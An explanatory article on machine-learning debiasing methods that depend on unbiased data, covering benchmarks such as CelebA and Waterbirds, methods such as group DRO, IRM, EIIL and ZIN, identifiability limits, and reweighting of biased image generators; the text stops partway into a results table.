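# Debiasing methods that require unbiased data: what they gain, what they lose and what can replace it

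## What is unbiased data, and where do debiasing methods ask for it?

In machine learning, debiasing means training or correcting a model so that it does not reproduce a distortion in its training data. Many debiasing methods work only if the user can supply some data without that distortion, such as a few hundred balanced examples or a held-out set for comparing settings. This requirement is awkward because anyone with plenty of undistorted data would have little need for a debiasing method.

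The standard example is a classifier that decides from a photograph of a face whether the person has blond hair. Researchers train it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for hair colour, gender and other attributes. The training portion holds 162,770 images, of which 1,387 (just under 1%) show blond men. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) notes that about 94% of the blond people are women. Hair colour is the core feature, the part of the input that should determine the label. Gender is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in these photographs but should not determine it. A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so this task has four groups.

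Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how wrong the model is on input xᵢ with label yᵢ. Every photograph counts the same. A model could get every blond man wrong and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

Something close to that happens. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a common image network this way. Its average accuracy on new photographs was 94.8%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it did worst, was 41.1%. In training, it got at least 99.9% right in every group. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar model's test accuracy on all four groups, shown here with the group sizes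 from *ExMap* (2024).

| Group | Training images | Share | Test accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% | 95.1% |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% | 99.3% |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% | 89.1% |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% | 47.2% |

These results are from 2019 and 2021, and this task is no longer hard. In a test in *SpurLens* (2025), the general image-and-text model Qwen2-VL, with no training on the task, correctly answered a yes-or-no question about hair colour for 96.6% of the blond men and 98.3% of the blond women. The underlying difficulty persists where data are scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods on small, heavily skewed image sets, chosen to imitate conditions in fields such as medical diagnosis. Many methods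 were hard to apply because they needed group labels, and the validation sets held too few minority examples to choose between models reliably.

### Three kinds of bias

"Bias" covers at least three faults in a dataset. Under-representation means that some kind of example is rarer in the data than it will be when the model is used. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the data but will not hold in use. Label bias is systematic error in the recorded labels that differs between groups.

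These biases can occur separately. Suppose only a tenth of the people in a hair-colour dataset are men, but blond hair is equally common in both sexes. Men are under-represented, but gender doesn't predict whether someone is blond. Now suppose half the people are men, but nearly all the blond people are women. Men are no longer under-represented, but gender is spuriously correlated with hair colour. Label bias would arise if annotators marked a woman with dark-blond hair as blond and a man with the same hair as not blond. Equalising the counts would not correct this, and a model that reproduced the labels perfectly would reproduce the double standard too.

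Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate the first two faults formally. They treat an input x as a core part x_core plus an attribute a, such as gender, and use Bayes' rule to write the probability of a label y as a product of three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y).

The first factor is the evidence from the core feature, which a good classifier should use. The middle factor is whatever evidence the attribute adds, and the last is how common the label is.

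The CelebA counts show what the middle factor does if we ignore the core feature for simplicity. Men make up 41.9% of the training photographs but only 5.7% of the blond people. The middle factor is therefore about 0.14 for a man, which lowers the probability of "blond" from the overall rate of 14.9% to 2.0%. For a woman it is about 1.6, which raises the probability to 24.2%. This pattern is true of CelebA, so relying on it is a mistake only when the model is used on data where the pattern does not hold.

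Yang and colleagues include that condition in their definitions. An attribute is spuriously correlated with a label if it is much more common alongside that label than overall in the training data, but not in the target data. One value of an attribute is under-represented if it is much rarer than another value in the training data but equally common in the target data. They also define class imbalance, where a label is too rare. The formula does not cover label bias because it assumes that the label y is correct.

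### Unbiased relative to what?

So a dataset is unbiased only relative to a target distribution, the population on which someone wants the model to do well. If the groups appear in shares α in the training data and β in the target, then for the first two faults "unbiased" means "drawn with shares β", and somebody has to choose β.

The choice of target greatly changes a classifier's score. CelebA's own test portion contains 180 blond men among 19,962 people, the same 0.9% as the training portion. If the target is more photographs like these, the training set is a fair sample and the classifier in the table scores 95.6%. The same classifier scores 82.7% if the target has equal numbers from all four groups, and 47.2% if the target is blond men.

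Sagawa and colleagues avoid choosing one β by looking for the model that does best under the least favourable mix of groups. The loss on any mix is a weighted average of its groups' losses, so it is highest when the mix contains only the worst group. This is the argument for worst-group accuracy, the usual score in this field. With this method, someone must still decide how to define the groups.

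The requirements for a clean dataset therefore depend on the bias it is meant to correct. For under-representation, the dataset needs the right share of each kind of example. For a spurious correlation, the spurious feature must carry no information about the label, whatever the group sizes. For label bias, the labels must be correct, or at least their errors must not favour one group. In each case, "clean" means free of one named bias, and others may remain. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) reports that in CelebA, more than 8% of the people who are not blond are bald or wear a hat, against about 0.05% of the blond people. Balancing by gender should weaken that pattern, since bald people are mostly men, but there is no reason to expect it to disappear.

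Removing one bias can strengthen another. UrbanCars is a set of car pictures in which the background and a second object both predict the type of car. In the *ExMap* experiments, accuracy after standard training fell by 8.2 points when only the background was unusual and by 14.2 when only the second object was. Correcting for the background alone cut the first loss to 0.3 points but raised the second to 29.2.

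### The benchmarks

Waterbirds is the other image benchmark that nearly every paper uses. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues made the dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto land or water backgrounds, so that 95% of the training images show a bird in its expected surroundings. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water.

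The Waterbirds validation set is clean only in the sense that its backgrounds don't predict the type of bird. It has 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each. Only 22% of the birds are waterbirds, so the set is not group-balanced, which would require equal numbers from every group. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds on purpose, which they could do only because they were constructing the images. They wanted to measure performance on the rare groups accurately and to compare methods under stable settings, and they warned that in a typical application the validation set would be as skewed as the training set.

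MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is whether the second sentence contains a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"), which splits the three labels into six groups. The smallest group, pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

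CivilComments contains reader comments on online articles, and the task is to identify the toxic ones. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, records whether each comment mentions any of eight identities, including female, Muslim and Black. Pairing each identity with each label, toxic or non-toxic, gives 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

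Liu and colleagues describe both text benchmarks as cases of spurious correlation, but Yang and colleagues list them under attribute imbalance instead. For MultiNLI, the counts in Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, partly support both descriptions. Negation words are correlated with contradiction, since 76% of the training pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with a third of all training pairs. But five in six contradictions contain no negation word, so the shortcut is much weaker than the background in Waterbirds. A method that does well on the image benchmarks and poorly on the text ones may simply correct a different fault from the one in the text data.

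Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, coloured so that colour correlates with the digit. It has several versions, and results from one do not carry over to another. *ExMap* uses two classes (digits up to 4, and digits above 4) and two colours, and 485 of its 50,000 training images have the other class's usual colour. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) varies the share of bias-conflicting examples, in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label, from 0.5% to 20%.

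### Where the clean data enters

A debiasing method can ask for clean data, or for the labels needed to construct it, at five points.

1. The whole training set. The user keeps equal numbers from every group, throws the rest away and trains as usual. Papers call this baseline SUBG.
2. A small reference set. Most of the training data stays skewed, and a much smaller set that follows the target distribution corrects the result. Deep feature reweighting, the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, is of this type.
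3. Group labels on the training data. The photographs can stay as they are, but someone has to record the spurious feature for all 162,770 of them. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), from Sagawa and colleagues, needs this. Group labels are not themselves clean data, but they let the user weight or cut a balanced set out of a skewed one, as long as no group is empty.
4. The validation set, the held-out data on which the user chooses settings and decides when to stop training. Just Train Twice, from Liu and colleagues, asks for group labels here and nowhere else, which for CelebA means 19,867 photographs.
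5. The test set. Learning from Failure trains without any bias labels, yet Lee and colleagues still had to grade it on an unbiased test set, as they did every other method. Without one, nobody could tell whether the debiasing had worked.

The fourth point is the easiest to overlook. A validation set drawn at random from a skewed training set is also skewed, and high accuracy on it mostly reflects the examples that a model can get right by relying on the bias. Lee and colleagues found that most earlier debiasing studies did not specify how they chose their settings. Validation labels also specify which bias a method should address, even when the method uses no group labels in training, as *ShortcutProbe* (2025) points out.

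### Why not train on clean data alone?

The first option in the list would make the others unnecessary if there were enough clean data. Usually there isn't, because the smallest group limits the size of a balanced set. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, so balancing its four groups leaves only 224 of 4,795 images. Balancing reduces CelebA to 5,548 photographs and MultiNLI to 9,126 sentence pairs. In all three cases, it discards more than 95% of the data.

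Discarding data hurts SUBG on MultiNLI. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, it reached 68.9% worst-group accuracy, only three points above standard training on all the data. Group DRO, which also keeps all the data, reached 77.7%.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried training only on the balanced part of the validation set, about 500 images for Waterbirds. A network trained from scratch on these images reached 35.6% worst-group accuracy, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing but above the 6.9% from training from scratch on the full skewed training set. A network that had first trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs, reached 89.3% with the same balanced images, compared with 74.9% for standard training from the same starting point. On CelebA, training only on balanced images gave 77.8% from scratch and 84.4% after ImageNet training.

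So training on clean data alone fails when the network has to learn from that data what a bird looks like, but it can do rather well when the network has already learned this in pretraining. Even then, it scored between three and four points lower than deep feature reweighting, which also uses the skewed training images. The ImageNet data used for pretraining wasn't clean either. Most ImageNet pictures labeled "butterfly" also show flowers, and most of its pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler holding one.

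## Why can a biased dataset not reveal its own bias?

An algorithm can't identify the spurious feature in a biased dataset from inputs and labels alone, however many examples it has, because two processes with different spurious features can produce exactly the same data. For example, it can't work out from the CelebA photographs and their labels that hair colour should matter and gender shouldn't, so it needs further information, such as clean data.

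### One dataset, two explanations

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. Each data point has a label Y and two features, X₁ and X₂, and all three are 0 or 1. Half the data come from one environment and half from another. An environment is a set of conditions under which someone collected data, such as one hospital or one country. The dataset does not record which environment each data point came from.

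In process A, X₁ causes the label, which equals X₁ 75% of the time and takes the opposite value otherwise. The label then causes X₂, which matches the label 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second. X₁ is therefore the core feature, and X₂ is spurious because its link to the label changes between environments.

In process B, X₂ causes the label, and the label matches X₂ 85% of the time in both environments. X₁ is generated from the label and matches it 80% of the time in the first environment and 70% in the second, so X₁ is now the spurious feature.

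Under both processes, X₁ matches the label in 75% of the pooled data from the two environments, X₂ matches it in 85%, and the two matches are independent. The share of the data with each combination of matches and mismatches is therefore the product of the two corresponding rates.

| Which features match the label | Process A | Process B | Share of pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
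| Only X₁ | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| Only X₂ | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

Each share divides evenly between Y = 0 and Y = 1, so these four numbers describe the whole distribution. More data would only give more precise estimates of the same four numbers.

When the two features disagree, X₂ is right about 65% of the time (0.2125 out of 0.325), so standard training produces a model that follows X₂ and is 85% accurate. Suppose this model is then used where the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. Under process A, where X₂ is spurious, its accuracy drops to 10%, while a model that followed X₁ would still score 75%. Under process B, where X₁ is spurious, it stays at 85%, while the model that followed X₁ drops to 10%.

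### How general is the problem?

Lin and colleagues prove that a rival explanation always exists for data pooled from several environments, where some features cause the label and others are spuriously related to it. There is always another way to divide the features into core and spurious that counts as core at least one feature that was spurious in the original division, and some process based on the new division generates exactly the same inputs and labels.

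The proof swaps the roles of two features. With one core feature x_v and one spurious feature x_s, the rules of probability allow us to write the joint distribution as

P(x_s) × P(y | x_s) × P(x_v | y, x_s).

This can be read as a way to generate the data. For Waterbirds, we would sample a background, then a label according to how often it occurs with that background, then a bird that fits both. The data would have the same distribution as before, but the background would now cause the label, and the bird would result from both.

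The theorem assumes that the learner has only inputs and labels. It defines core features as the direct causes of the label, which together with independent noise determine it. It also allows any causal process, however strange, so knowledge of how the data were made can rule out explanations that the inputs and labels alone cannot. For example, anyone who knows how Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds can reject a process in which the background of a photograph causes the label and the bird comes after the label.

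The theorem implies that no method is guaranteed to learn the right feature from a biased dataset without further information or assumptions, although a method may still do so. A method can also do well on a benchmark if its inductive bias (its built-in preference for some solutions over others) happens to suit that benchmark.

The problem also matters less when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. In Waterbirds the bird always determines the label, while the background sometimes doesn't match it. With unlimited data, a model would have to use the bird to avoid all mistakes, whatever the causal structure. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue similarly in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that if some predictor makes no errors in any environment, standard training can in principle find it, given data from many environments. They expect more trouble when the label does not come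 from the input, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

### The test on Colored MNIST

Process A describes the version of Colored MNIST that Arjovsky and colleagues built. Digits 0 to 4 have the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 have the label 1, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so the digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time. Colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test set.

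Lin and colleagues built a second version using process B. In this version, the label follows colour 85% of the time. Shape is the spurious feature, and it matches the label at rates of 80% and 70% in training and 10% in the test set. They then ran the same methods on both versions.

| Method | Given the environments? | Test accuracy, original | Test accuracy, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
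| Environment inference (EIIL) | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Standard training on the core feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Standard training relies on colour in both versions and EIIL relies on shape, so each is right on only one version. Learning from Failure, which also works without environment labels, scored only 21.2% on the original version and 74.2% on the reversed one. Only IRM came near the best achievable score on both.

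Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to learn a representation of the input, Φ(x), for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. For the usual loss functions, this means that the expected label given Φ(x) must be the same in every environment. In the original Colored MNIST, a model that uses colour should be 80% confident in the first environment and 90% confident in the second, so no single colour-based model is optimal in both. A model that uses shape should be 75% confident in both.

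Finding such a representation exactly is a difficult nested optimisation, so Arjovsky and colleagues minimise a simpler quantity,

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here Φ is the whole model and Rᵉ is its average loss in environment e. The number w multiplies the model's output, making it more or less confident. If a small change in w would reduce the loss in some environment, the model is not optimal there and the second term is positive. The setting λ determines how much weight this term gets relative to ordinary accuracy.

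IRM needs training data that is still separated by environment, but Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers commonly shuffle their data. The handwritten digits used to build MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Shuffling discarded the information about which patterns hold across writers.

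The good scores in the table do not show that IRM is generally reliable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures of the simplified objective on other variants of Colored MNIST, most clearly where colour was the feature to keep. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) cites a comparison across image datasets in which neither IRM nor related methods consistently beat standard training once all methods were tuned equally carefully.

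**Environment inference.** EIIL, the method of Creager and colleagues, is meant for cases where nobody recorded the environments. It has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, normally by standard training.
2. Hold that model fixed and split the training data into two artificial environments, choosing the split that makes the IRM penalty for the reference model as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on these two environments with IRM or group DRO.

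If the reference model predicts from colour, the most damaging split puts the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. The relation between colour and label then reverses between the environments, while shape still matches the label 75% of the time in both, so the final model drops colour and keeps shape.

Keeping shape is the right result in the original Colored MNIST. In the reversed version, the pooled data have the same distribution as in the original, so the reference model again relies on colour and the split is the same. The final model therefore keeps shape again and discards colour, which is now the true cause of the label.

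Creager and colleagues say that EIIL needs either advance knowledge of the spurious feature or a reference model that relies on it. They tested this by varying the share of flipped labels in the original Colored MNIST. When more than 20% were flipped, colour predicted the label better than shape did, so standard training relied on colour, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM. Shape was the better predictor when fewer than 10% were flipped. Standard training then relied on shape and did well, but EIIL based its environments on shape and failed. When they replaced the reference model with one hand-coded to use colour, EIIL worked at every level of label noise.

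The gains are substantial on data where the assumption roughly holds. EIIL raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with true group labels. On CivilComments, EIIL raised it from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for group DRO. But for CivilComments, the researchers chose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels.

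### What can break the tie?

No number of skewed examples can distinguish process A from process B, so the information needed has to come from outside the pooled inputs and labels. One source is clean data, such as a fresh sample in which the spurious feature carries no information about the label and so matches it half the time. Under process A, X₁ would match the label 75% of the time and X₂ 50%. Under process B, X₁ would match it 50% of the time and X₂ 85%. A hundred such examples would normally be enough to tell the two processes apart.

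The sample has to be fresh, though. Suppose someone instead cuts a balanced subset out of the skewed data, so that X₂ no longer predicts the label. They will get the same subset under either process, with X₁ matching the label 75% of the time and X₂ 50%, even if X₂ is the true cause. Balancing adds only the person's own decision that X₂ is spurious. That decision is valuable if it is right, but no one can confirm it from the subset.

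Environment labels are a second source of information, and IRM uses them. With the environments kept separate, one feature in process A stays at 75% while the other rises from 80% to 90%. In process B, one feature stays at 85% while the other falls from 80% to 70%.

An assumption can also be used to identify the bias. The most common is that a network learns the bias first because it is easier to learn. EIIL relies on a version of this assumption, and on Waterbirds it worked better with a reference model that had not finished training. Creager and colleagues attribute this to networks picking up background colour early. The assumption is often reasonable for images, but it is false for the reversed Colored MNIST, where the quickly learned feature is the right one.

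Group labels inferred in similar ways also tend to be less accurate than real ones. Delzer and Bender tried replacing group labels with labels from SpRAy, which clusters maps of the pixels a model relied on. Corrections were usually weaker with these labels than with the true ones. They also warn that when groups differ greatly in size, SpRAy may pick up features that vary together by chance.

General knowledge about the world is another possible source. *SpurLens* uses the language model GPT-4 to list objects that often appear in pictures of a given class without being part of it, then filters the list with further questions, such as whether the object can exist without the class. GPT-4's answers come from what it learned elsewhere, so the impossibility result does not apply to them.

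### When do time and place help?

Many datasets record something about each example besides its input and label, such as the time or place of a photograph. Lin and colleagues use these auxiliary variables, Z, to reconstruct the environments. Their method, ZIN, learns a function ρ(Z) that assigns each example to one of a few environments, two by default. It searches for the assignment that most exposes unstable features while it trains a model to avoid them. Unlike EIIL, it bases the assignment only on Z.

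They prove that this finds the core features if Z meets two conditions. In these conditions, H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once X is known.

- **Z must not disturb the core features.** For every assignment ρ, H(Y | X_core, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_core). Someone who already knows the core features would learn nothing more about the label from Z.
- **Z must expose every spurious feature.** For each spurious feature there must be some assignment ρ that makes H(Y | X_spurious, ρ(Z)) smaller than H(Y | X_spurious) by at least a fixed amount. In other words, its relation to the label must differ between the environments.

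The method discards a core feature if the first condition fails and keeps a spurious one if the second fails. The proof covers cases where the method selects from separate features or combines them linearly, so it does not extend to neural networks in general.

Lin and colleagues showed how much the choice of Z matters by simulating data on a map where the strength of the spurious correlation changed from south to north but not from west to east. ZIN scored 77.2% in the worst test environment when it used the north–south coordinate as Z. It scored only 16.8% with the west–east coordinate, which breaks the second condition, about the same as standard training (16.6%). Splitting the data by the inputs and labels themselves, which breaks the first condition, gave 58.9%. This last case applies to EIIL, which assigns each training example separately and so in effect uses the example's own input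 and label as Z.

Results on real data were more mixed. The team trained models on CelebA to recognise smiling, with gender as the spurious feature and other annotations, such as "young" and "eyeglasses", as Z. Worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, the same as with standard training, and rose to 67.3% with seven. IRM with the true gender labels reached 75.0%. One of the seven annotations was "high cheekbones", which annotators may well tick more often when a person smiles. If so, it breaks the first condition, and the 67.3% is partly due to luck or to the other six annotations.

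In classifying land cover from satellite data, location worked better as Z than climate (66.1% against 62.5% on a continent absent from training). Lin and colleagues attribute this to climate itself helping to predict land cover. EIIL scored 64.8% on the same continent without any auxiliary variable, so its assumption seems to have held.

Users cannot check either condition from the data alone, because both refer to the core and spurious features that the method is supposed to find. They need enough outside knowledge of how the data arose to argue that, for example, the date of a photograph has no effect on the label except through the core features. This requires less than knowing the spurious feature, and dates and locations often come with the data.

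### How different must the environments be?

Environment labels are useless if the environments are alike. If X₂ in process A matched the label 85% of the time in both environments, and X₁ in process B matched it 75% of the time in both, we could not tell the two processes apart even with environment labels. Splitting one dataset into random halves creates environments that are alike in this way.

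Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this with a quantity, γ. It is the largest gap between environments in the average value of any spurious feature when the core features are held fixed. If the gap depends on the core features, γ is its root mean square. In their main model, all variables are Gaussian and each environment shifts the spurious features in proportion to the label. If these shifts are the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the core features.

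When the environments do differ, the number of examples needed from each is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where d is the number of dimensions in the input, k is the number that are core, and |E| is the number of environments. Halving γ therefore quadruples the data required. The toy example behaves in the same way: telling match rates of 84% and 86% apart takes about 25 times as many examples as telling 80% and 90% apart.

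The environments have to differ in every spurious direction. A large γ doesn't ensure this, because it may come from one spurious feature while the others stay the same. The general guarantee in Zhou and colleagues requires at least d − k + 1 environments, or 17 for an input with 20 dimensions of which 4 are core. Most datasets don't offer that many, but fewer can be enough. In their simulations, which used four environments and inputs of this size, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features correctly selected from 20% to 100%.

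Their results on image benchmarks are weaker evidence. On Colored MNIST, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 61% at γ = 0 to 84% at γ = 0.8, but standard training's rose almost as much, from 54% to 76%. If diversity helped mainly by letting IRM identify the core feature, IRM's lead should have grown by more than one point. For the "high diversity" condition on CelebA and Waterbirds, the researchers removed the shared bias, so any method should have improved.

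### Can the answer be there but too hard to compute?

Even with enough data and sufficiently different environments, finding the core features may take too long. The obvious method is to try every combination of features and keep the one that predicts well and is stable across environments, but the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of features. Choosing 4 features out of 20 gives 4,845 combinations, which are easy to check, while choosing 4 out of 200 gives about 65 million. In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

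They also prove a conditional result. There are families of datasets, with as few as two environments, in which a single core direction is identifiable and exhaustive search finds it from a moderate number of examples, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find it even approximately. (A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

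The proof depends on an assumption about a different problem, which Zhou and colleagues call a samplable supervised sparse recovery primitive. They assume that one can quickly generate labelled examples whose labels depend on a single hidden combination of a few features among many, that a known score can be used to check for the right combination, and that no fast algorithm can find it. The motivation is the planted clique problem, the task of finding a group of fully connected points that someone has hidden in a random network. Researchers widely believe that no fast algorithm can do this when the group is small enough. But Zhou and colleagues do not derive their assumption from planted clique, and they show that their problem is easy in a simple version where the label is directly correlated with the hidden features.

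The construction also limits what the result shows about bias. It takes examples from the problem assumed to be hard and adds one spurious feature, whose correlation with the label changes between environments. This change makes the spurious feature easy to detect. Finding the hidden combination that predicts the label is hard, but by assumption it would be just as hard without the spurious feature.

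*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that, even with two environments, deciding whether any non-trivial linear predictor is stable across them is NP-hard. ("Non-trivial" excludes a predictor that ignores every feature, which is stable but useless.) So no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. In late November 2026, Basu and Sabin still treated P versus NP as unsolved in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

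Both results concern the hardest cases, and the usual benchmarks are probably not among them. Zhou and colleagues argue that Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds have a few spurious features whose correlation with the label shifts strongly between environments. A fast check can then find these features by computing each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and selecting those whose correlation changes.

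## How does a small reference set correct a biased image generator?

An image generator learns from a collection of pictures to produce new ones that resemble them. If 90% of the faces in the collection are women's, roughly 90% of the generated faces will be too. This under-representation of men is hard to correct because often nobody has recorded the gender of the people in the pictures.

In *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, Choi, Grover and colleagues (2020) proposed using a second, smaller set of images that already has the right mix. Neither set needs gender labels, but the user has to know which set each image came from. Training on the small set alone gives the generator too few examples, and training on both sets with equal weight for every image preserves most of the skew. Their method keeps all the images but changes how much each one counts.

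### From a classifier to a weight

Write p_ref(x) for the probability density of an image x in the reference distribution and p_bias(x) for its density in the biased one. The generator should have a low average loss ℓ over the reference distribution, but most of the available images come from the biased one. Multiplying and dividing by p_bias(x) connects the two averages:

E_ref[ℓ(x)] = ∫ p_bias(x) × [p_ref(x) / p_bias(x)] × ℓ(x) dx = E_bias[w(x) ℓ(x)], with w(x) = p_ref(x) / p_bias(x).

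The importance weight w(x) is above 1 for images that are too rare in the biased set and below 1 for images that are too common.

Nobody knows either density, and estimating the density of photographs is very difficult. A classifier can estimate the ratio directly, however. Let Y = 1 if an image came from the reference set and Y = 0 if it came from the biased set. By Bayes' rule, the best possible classifier outputs

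c(x) = P(Y=1) p_ref(x) / [P(Y=1) p_ref(x) + P(Y=0) p_bias(x)].

Dividing c(x) by 1 − c(x) cancels the denominator and leaves the density ratio times P(Y=1)/P(Y=0). Therefore

w(x) = γ × c(x) / [1 − c(x)], with γ = P(Y=0) / P(Y=1).

The full procedure has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell reference images from biased ones, with equal numbers of each in every batch, so that γ = 1. Without this balancing, the classifier tended to assign every image to the larger set.
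2. Use its output to compute a weight for each biased image, and give every reference image a weight of 1.
3. Train the generator on both sets, multiplying each image's loss by its weight.

The formula needs accurate probabilities, so Choi and colleagues also checked the classifier's calibration. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 30% of the images it rates as 30% likely to come from the reference set do come from there.

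### What the weights cost

Suppose the biased set has 9,000 women and 1,000 men, half the people in the reference set are women, and the sets differ in no other way. The ideal weights are then

- 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for each woman, and
- 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for each man.

The best classifier would give each image of a woman a 36% chance of coming from the reference set and each image of a man an 83% chance. The women's and men's weights each add up to 5,000, which is the balance we wanted.

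The price is a noisier average, because half the total weight now rests on 1,000 images. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted images that would give a similarly precise average:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 10,000² / (9,000 × 0.556² + 1,000 × 5²) = 100,000,000 / 27,778 = 3,600.

The 10,000 images therefore have an effective sample size of about 3,600, or 36%, which is still better than cutting the set down to 1,000 men and 1,000 women. If the biased set were 80% women, the weights would be 0.625 for women and 2.5 for men, and the effective sample size would be 64%. Weighting doesn't add any new images of men, though. It only gives the same 1,000 more influence on training.

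### The CelebA experiments

Choi and colleagues tested the method on CelebA by dividing its photographs into biased and reference sets. They used the gender and hair labels only to construct these sets and evaluate the results. The reference sets were 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% as large as the biased set. They used BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones.

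Their measure of bias, fairness discrepancy, is the distance between the group shares in the reference distribution and those in the generated images:

f = ‖E_ref[p(u | x)] − E_gen[p(u | x)]‖₂.

A separate classifier estimates p(u | x), the probability that the person in image x belongs to group u. If a generator should produce 50% women but produces 70%, the shares of women and men are each off by 0.2, and the discrepancy is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28.

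The table shows how much weighting reduced the discrepancy, averaged over the reference set sizes. The effective sample sizes are those the ideal weights would give. The "conditional" alternative is a generator trained on both sets, with each image labelled by the set it came from, and then used to produce images of the reference type.

| Biased set | Effective sample size | Reduction against unweighted training | Reduction against conditional generator |
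|---|---|---|---|
| 90% women | 36% | 49.3% | 25.0% |
| 80% women | 64% | 23.9% | 12.2% |
| Four groups by gender and black hair, from 6.3% to 43.7% | 49% | 32.5% | 4.4% |

The unweighted generator also trained on the reference images, so its training data was less skewed than the first column suggests. Combining a set that is 90% women with an equally large set that is 50% women gives a set that is 70% women. One batch of 100 faces from the unweighted generator had 67 women, and a batch from the weighted one had 52. Training on the reference set alone produced no recognisable images.

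Weighting made the images slightly worse. Choi and colleagues also point out that although the groups become more balanced, the additional men all derive from a small number of real ones, so other features vary less, which the discrepancy doesn't measure. They also trained a classifier on real and generated faces to predict CelebA's "attractive" label. Using faces from the weighted generator cut the gender disparity in the classifier's predictions from 0.032 to 0.002, but accuracy fell from 79% to 75%.

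The density-ratio classifier was less reliable than it first appears. If the two sets differ only in their group shares, one can calculate the lowest loss (cross-entropy) that any classifier can reach. For the 90% set this minimum is 0.591, and the trained classifier reached 0.605. For the four-group set the minimum is 0.619, and the classifier reached 0.654. Choi and colleagues consider the classifier's losses very close to the minimums. But guessing would give a loss of 0.693, so in the four-group case the classifier achieved only about half of the possible improvement over guessing. It did so with a reference set as large as the biased one, which few users would have.

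### When the reference set is really small

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2022), in *Fair Generative Models via Transfer Learning*, reran the method with reference sets as small as 2.5% of the size of the biased set. They found the ratio classifier inaccurate and difficult to train, and proposed fairTL, which doesn't use one. It trains a GAN on all the images, then continues training it on the reference set alone. Deep feature reweighting, a method for classifiers by Kirichenko and colleagues, similarly trains on skewed data first and then on clean data.

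Continuing to train a GAN on so few images can make it repeat a handful of pictures. To prevent this, the improved version, fairTL++, temporarily freezes the discriminator's lowest layers, which have little to do with gender, and keeps a frozen copy of the old discriminator to provide a second score of image quality.

The table gives the results for the set with 90% women. The second number in each cell is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of generated images with those of a gender-balanced set of real images. Lower is better for both numbers.

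| Reference size | Weighting: discrepancy / FID | fairTL: discrepancy / FID | fairTL++: discrepancy / FID |
|---|---|---|---|
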